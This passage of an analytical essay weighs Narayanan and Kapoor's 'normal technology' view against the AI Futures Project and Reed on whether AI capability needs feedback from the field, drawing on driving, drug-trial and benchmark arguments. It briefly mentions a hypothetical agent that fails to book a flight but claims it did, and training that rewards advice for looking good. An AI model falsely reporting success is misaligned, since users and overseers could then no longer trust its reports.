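The driving example is weaker evidence than it looks, because safety was not the only thing that delayed self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that inadequate hardware slowed progress in deep neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. The two decades therefore don't show how long the same feedback loop would take if developers started it with today's methods and computers.

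A model needs access to workplaces to learn their unwritten knowledge, but it wouldn't necessarily learn slowly there. New employees often pick up a firm's habits within months, and copies of one model could work in thousands of firms at once, if those firms agreed to pool what the copies learned. Capability would then grow through deployment, but it could still grow quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how much of the knowledge in an occupation is unwritten, so it is hard to say how much a model could learn without workplace access.

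The need for experiments on people is the hardest part of the argument to rebut, because a laboratory with better algorithms and more computers would still have to wait for the results.

### Slow impact is a separate claim

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a claim about impact, which is easy to confuse with the claim about capability. They argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however fast AI methods improve, because diffusion is slow.

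Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Productivity statistics showed little benefit for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of a similar delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

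Either claim could be true without the other. Capability can grow faster than adoption, but a model might also need years of practice in hospitals to become a good doctor and then spread through the health system quickly. Evidence that companies adopt AI slowly therefore supports the claim about impact but shows little about whether capability can grow without deployment.

The AI Futures Project disputes the claim about impact too. It argues that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious institutions, will set the pace. In its scenario, AI laboratories, governments and the military matter most, and slow adoption by hospitals would do little to delay any of them. As evidence that people can adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, it cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions.

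Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, read the medical evidence differently. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for routine jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys may have measured different things, since "clinical decisions" covers more than diagnosis. Both sides accept that many doctors use AI but disagree about whether this use amounts to deep change.

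The claim about impact also has an exception that its proponents acknowledge. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that attackers can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They argue that AI will change jobs slowly because diffusion is slow, but their argument about misuse depends on whether new abilities help attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. A model that learned to hack entirely inside a laboratory could therefore have effects soon after criminals obtained it.

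### How little experience could a learner need?

The AI Futures Project answers the claim about capability by pointing out that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's decades-long feedback loops depend on the assumption that AI can't become more sample-efficient than it is now, or at least can't become more sample-efficient than people.

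The group sees no justification for that assumption. It thinks forecasters should estimate sample efficiency, which it expects to improve as AI systems get more computing power, better algorithms and a larger role in their own development. It sees no reason for improvement to stop at the human level, especially since people differ greatly in how much practice they need.

It treats knowledge of society the same way. Some people become very good social scientists by reading history and dealing with other people, and few of them run formal experiments. A more efficient learner might therefore learn more than any person from the same books and conversations.

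This is a good objection to treating the history of self-driving cars as a forecast. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend entirely on the assumption that the AI Futures Project attributes to them. In *AI as Normal Technology* they had already questioned whether any single algorithm could learn from few examples in every context. Language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a user's request, but this works only for a limited set of tasks. Their point about drug tests and economic policy is about the cost of experiments, which a better learner still has to run.

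The example of teenagers also leaves out the difference between learning a skill and showing that the skill is reliable. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a rate of $\lambda = 10^{-8}$ per mile. If a self-driving car had the same rate, the chance that it would drive $m$ miles without a fatal crash would be

$$P = e^{-\lambda m}$$

For a crash-free record to show with 95% confidence that the car is safer than people, this chance must be at most 5%. That requires $m \ge -\ln(0.05)/\lambda$, or about 300 million miles, no matter how long the car took to learn to drive. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each covering 30,000 miles a year, would finish the test in a year, but someone would first have to allow 10,000 unproven cars on the roads.

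Developers can gather evidence sooner from minor crashes or simulation if they assume that these predict fatal crashes. Society demands far less evidence from a teenage driver, partly because examiners have long experience of how people drive after passing the test and partly because one teenager's bad habits don't appear in 10,000 cars at once. Better sample efficiency could therefore remove most of the time an AI system spends learning but leave much of the time people need before they can trust it.

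### When there are no examples to learn from

Reed replies that better sample efficiency doesn't help where the relevant data doesn't exist, which he thinks is true of most kinds of work. The internet contains plenty of descriptions, commentary and advice about raising money for a company or negotiating with an armed group, but almost no record of the steps people took while doing it. Programming is the main exception, because the code programmers leave behind is the work itself. A model therefore practises programming when it learns to predict code, but it doesn't practise becoming president by learning to predict a president's biography. Reed gives the example of the tabletop game Dominion, where Anthropic's Claude writes convincingly about strategy but isn't great at choosing one. He attributes this to training that rewards advice for looking good rather than for winning.

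A simple formula shows what this argument requires. Let $n$ be the number of examples of a task, $m$ the number of examples of related work, $t$ the share of each related example's value that carries over, and $e$ the learner's sample efficiency. The useful experience is then

$$N = e\,(n + t\,m)$$

With 1,000 examples of the task and no transfer, a hundredfold gain in efficiency is equivalent to having 100,000 examples. With no examples and no transfer, $N$ is zero at any level of efficiency, as Reed says. But if the learner has no examples of the task, a million examples of related work, and a transfer rate of 0.1%, it has the equivalent of 1,000 examples, and a hundredfold gain in efficiency again raises that to 100,000.

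Reed's argument therefore holds only if direct examples are lacking and transfer is close to zero. The controlled experiments on small models found uneven but usually positive transfer, though none tested anything like a negotiation.

Reed gives a reason to expect little transfer. He cites an account by Mechanize, which builds RL environments, in which one engineer spends a week on an environment that fixes a single observed failure in a leading model. He reasons that if RL taught broad skills, laboratories wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time, and they would have shown convincing evidence that it does by now. This is suggestive, but laboratories publish little about their training and have a commercial reason to fix specific failures even if general skill is improving. Models can also now generate some kinds of environment for a few dollars per task.

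The Dominion example also supports less than Reed claims. It is good evidence that reading about a task isn't the same as practising it. But a computer can simulate Dominion, so a laboratory could train a model on the game by self-play, as AlphaZero trained on chess. The example doesn't show how many tasks lack both records and a simulator.

He has a more fundamental argument for why some practice can't be simulated, which he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Buyers reveal what they want through their choices, and they can't choose between products that nobody has offered them. A laboratory could build a simulated shop to train a model to run a real one, but it would have to invent the customers' preferences. Even a better search couldn't find these facts in advance, because they come into existence when people deal with one another.

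Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes around 12 hours. He spends weeks planning before each game, but his plans are almost useless after the first five minutes because the other players do things he didn't expect. He suggests that a model that had improved only inside a data centre would run into much the same problem outside it.

This argument is convincing for new products and for bargaining, where the outcome depends on what particular people want. It is less convincing as a general barrier. Past purchases and interviews reveal much about what people will want, and a laboratory can pay people to try a product without releasing the model that designed it. Cursor is an intermediate case, because its team could train a coding agent mainly in simulated environments but needed live reactions to learn when programmers wanted a suggestion.

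Markets also change in response to AI. Reed credits the researcher Herbie Bradley with the point that companies may reorganise their work once AI takes over part of it, so data collected beforehand would no longer describe the remaining tasks. If so, developers would need fresh feedback with each generation of models, which could hold capability growth to the pace of deployment. But nobody has measured how quickly such data goes out of date.

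Reed warns readers that he makes bombastic claims, "often flippantly". He calls the assertion about missing data partly a guess and says he isn't entirely sure he understands the point about markets. He also suggests that a laboratory could get around the problem by recreating parts of the economy itself. It could, for example, build factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, or take over industries one at a time. It would then learn from the field without releasing its model, though Reed expects cost and time to limit the pace.

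He argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce a system that is superhuman at everything, not that progress will be slow. He still thinks superintelligence is possible and that the world will almost certainly look nothing like normal in 50 years.

### Proving a theorem and testing a drug

Two cases near opposite ends of the range show what feedback from the field can and can't add:

| | Proving a theorem | Finding out whether a drug helps patients |
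|---|---|---|
| What a computer can simulate | The whole check, if the proof is in a formal language | Parts of the chemistry, such as how a molecule might attach to its target |
| What people have to observe | Nothing in the outside world, though a person should confirm that the formal statement is the intended one | What happens to patients who take the drug and to similar patients who don't |
| Time for one check | Typically minutes of computing | Often 10 to 15 years of trials |
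| Cost of a wrong attempt | A little computing | Possible harm to patients |
| What a better learner saves | Failed attempts | Failed trials, but not the time that patients' outcomes take |

A proof checker needs no information from outside the computer. If checking one attempt takes a minute, one machine can check more than 500,000 a year, and a laboratory can run thousands of machines. That is enough feedback for RL if the model sometimes succeeds.

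A mathematical proof takes longer to check when it isn't written in formal language. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, announced that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, while working with Claude. About a week later, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* still described the claim as unverified. Experts have to read such a proof line by line, or someone has to translate it into a form that a program can check. But a laboratory can hire experts, and AI systems can help with the translation, so nobody has to wait for an event in the outside world.

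Computers can help screen molecules for promising drugs. But whether a drug helps a patient depends on the whole body, the disease, the patient's other medicines, and side effects that may take months to appear. Nobody has a model of all this that is good enough to replace testing in patients.

Existing medical records help, but they can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, a medical-records company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. The tool was partly predicting a diagnosis from its treatment, and that information wasn't available when hospitals needed a warning.

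In his July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that clinical trials often require thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. A standard approximation shows why the numbers are so large. Suppose that 10% of patients die within a year under existing treatment, and that the new drug would reduce this to 8%. Researchers give the drug to one group and the existing treatment to another. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two death rates, the number of patients needed in each group is about

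$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With these death rates, each group needs about 3,200 patients, and the researchers have to follow them for a year. A smarter analyst would still need a trial of roughly this size, because deaths vary by chance between groups.

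Better AI could still speed up medicine considerably. More effective drugs allow smaller trials, and one that halved the death rate from 10% to 5% would need only about 430 patients in each group. If one candidate in ten works, researchers can expect to run ten trials per success, and a model that raised the odds to one in two would cut that to two. Companies can also run trials in parallel. The AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligent system could help cut red tape, which might remove some of the years that trials spend on administration. Trials would still have to follow patients for a year to measure survival.

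Researchers can shorten the wait by measuring something that changes sooner, such as the size of a tumour. This creates the same problem as a weak verifier, because a drug can improve the early measurement without helping patients live longer.

The need for drug trials limits medical progress more firmly than it limits the growth of AI capability. A model could learn from decades of published trials and from laboratory experiments, and become much better than any person at predicting which drugs will work, but it still couldn't prove that a particular drug works without a trial. Running the trial wouldn't require the developer to release the model, because patients take the drug and never use the model that designed it. The developer would still have to wait years for the results.

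Economic policy is harder than either case. A government can rarely try a policy on a random half of the country, the effects may take years, and nobody can rerun the decade without the policy. Software is much closer to mathematics. A sales negotiation falls in between, because the result is clear after some weeks but a laboratory can imitate the other party only roughly. Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor their critics estimate how much economically important work has checks like those for a drug, which would make the dispute easier to judge.

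### Where the two sides agree

At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. They found none, and in November they published their joint statement in Asterisk.

They expect AI systems to match or beat human experts on every task in most existing benchmarks in the next few years. They think this could happen by 2027 or 2028 for every capability benchmark in the technical reports on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, including tests of coding and machine-learning engineering. A single system might do it without special tuning for each test.

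Both sides also accept that a high score overstates how useful a system is, but they disagree about how much. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks often fail to measure the skill they were meant to measure. Their original essay gave the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. That result shows little about legal work such as preparing a court filing, where no single answer is correct and experts disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The forecasters think the gap between scores and usefulness is smaller, and they treat some benchmarks, including RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. The maintainers who rejected test-passing code provide some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view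 of the gap.

The five also agree that they wouldn't be especially surprised if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Such a system might usually succeed but occasionally do something no travel agent would, such as failing to book the flight and then claiming it had. The forecasters think developers will plausibly fix this kind of fault within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

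Narayanan and Kapoor think no one can build strong AGI in the laboratory, because they treat AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. The forecasters disagree, and think automated AI research will more likely than not lead to superintelligence within a decade. Both sides expect the benchmarks to saturate, so high scores on them can't show who is right.

### What would change their minds?

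The joint statement contains the clearest test of the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. A footnote in their September 2025 guide adds an earlier warning sign: they write that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. They expect that if the thesis is wrong, all of it will be wrong.

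Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's impact will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they wouldn't treat a single new model, weak or strong, as evidence for or against their view. When interest in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people, they told the new readers that they had misunderstood it. This position is consistent, but it makes their claim about capability hard to test before the decade is over.

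They have offered some nearer-term tests. In the original essay they predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe people are already close to the best possible performance at both, so these predictions test whether AI can far surpass people outside games and similar tasks. They also planned to use their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents, to give early warning when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They think this level of capability is necessary for large effects but not always sufficient.

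By July 2026 Narayanan had become more open to the idea of AI self-improvement. The September guide had described the AI community as nowhere close to it. In his keynote, Narayanan called it achievable in the laboratory and said he took companies' plans for it seriously. He argued that it wouldn't automatically bring humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence, which he treats as separate kinds of progress. A laboratory can check whether a model runs faster or costs less, so AI systems might greatly improve speed and cost by themselves. The same may not hold for creativity, because researchers don't yet know how to test for it.

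He described his ideas about creativity as hypotheses that need evidence, and his group was then running an experiment that gave AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that human researchers had solved but not yet published. The agents can't find the answer online, and the researchers who solved the problem can judge their work. If agents did well on many such problems, that would weaken his claim that open-ended research resists automation.

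His argument that the remaining limits lie outside the laboratory is strong for medicine and for weather forecasting, where chaos makes precise predictions a year ahead impossible. He also claims that a surprising number of other tasks have similar limits, and that people are already close to them. He gives little evidence of how many tasks are like this, so this part of the argument remains a conjecture.

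On the other side, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* in May that an AI able to develop its own successor could arrive within two years, possibly sooner. By then, the *AI 2027* forecasters had moved their dates for strong AGI later. Their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published the scenario in April 2025, and by the joint statement two of them had moved theirs two years later and the third four years later. They attribute the change to events since publication and to improvements in their forecasting model. They therefore revise their estimates in response to evidence, but they don't name a result in their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor or in the joint statement that would persuade them that strong AGI needs feedback from the field. Their reasoning implies one, because the comparison with teenagers would be much weaker if each new generation of models needed about as many examples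 as the last to learn an unfamiliar skill.

Reed thinks no one has convincingly shown that RL generalises well beyond the tasks a model has practised. A developer that showed this would considerably weaken his case, but not his point that some facts about buyers don't exist in advance.

Both teams said in the joint statement that they were still working together on metrics that would show in advance which of their predicted futures was arriving. One useful measure would be how long a model takes to learn a job it has never practised. Researchers could place it in an occupation whose working records were not in its training data, let it work under supervision, and count the weeks until experts rated it as highly as an experienced employee. If it needed a few weeks, the AI Futures Project would be right about efficiency, and the need for field experience would delay progress only briefly. If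 it were still making a newcomer's mistakes after a year, Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow, separate learning in each sector would look much stronger. If it matched experienced staff on its first day, the work wouldn't have needed feedback from the field.
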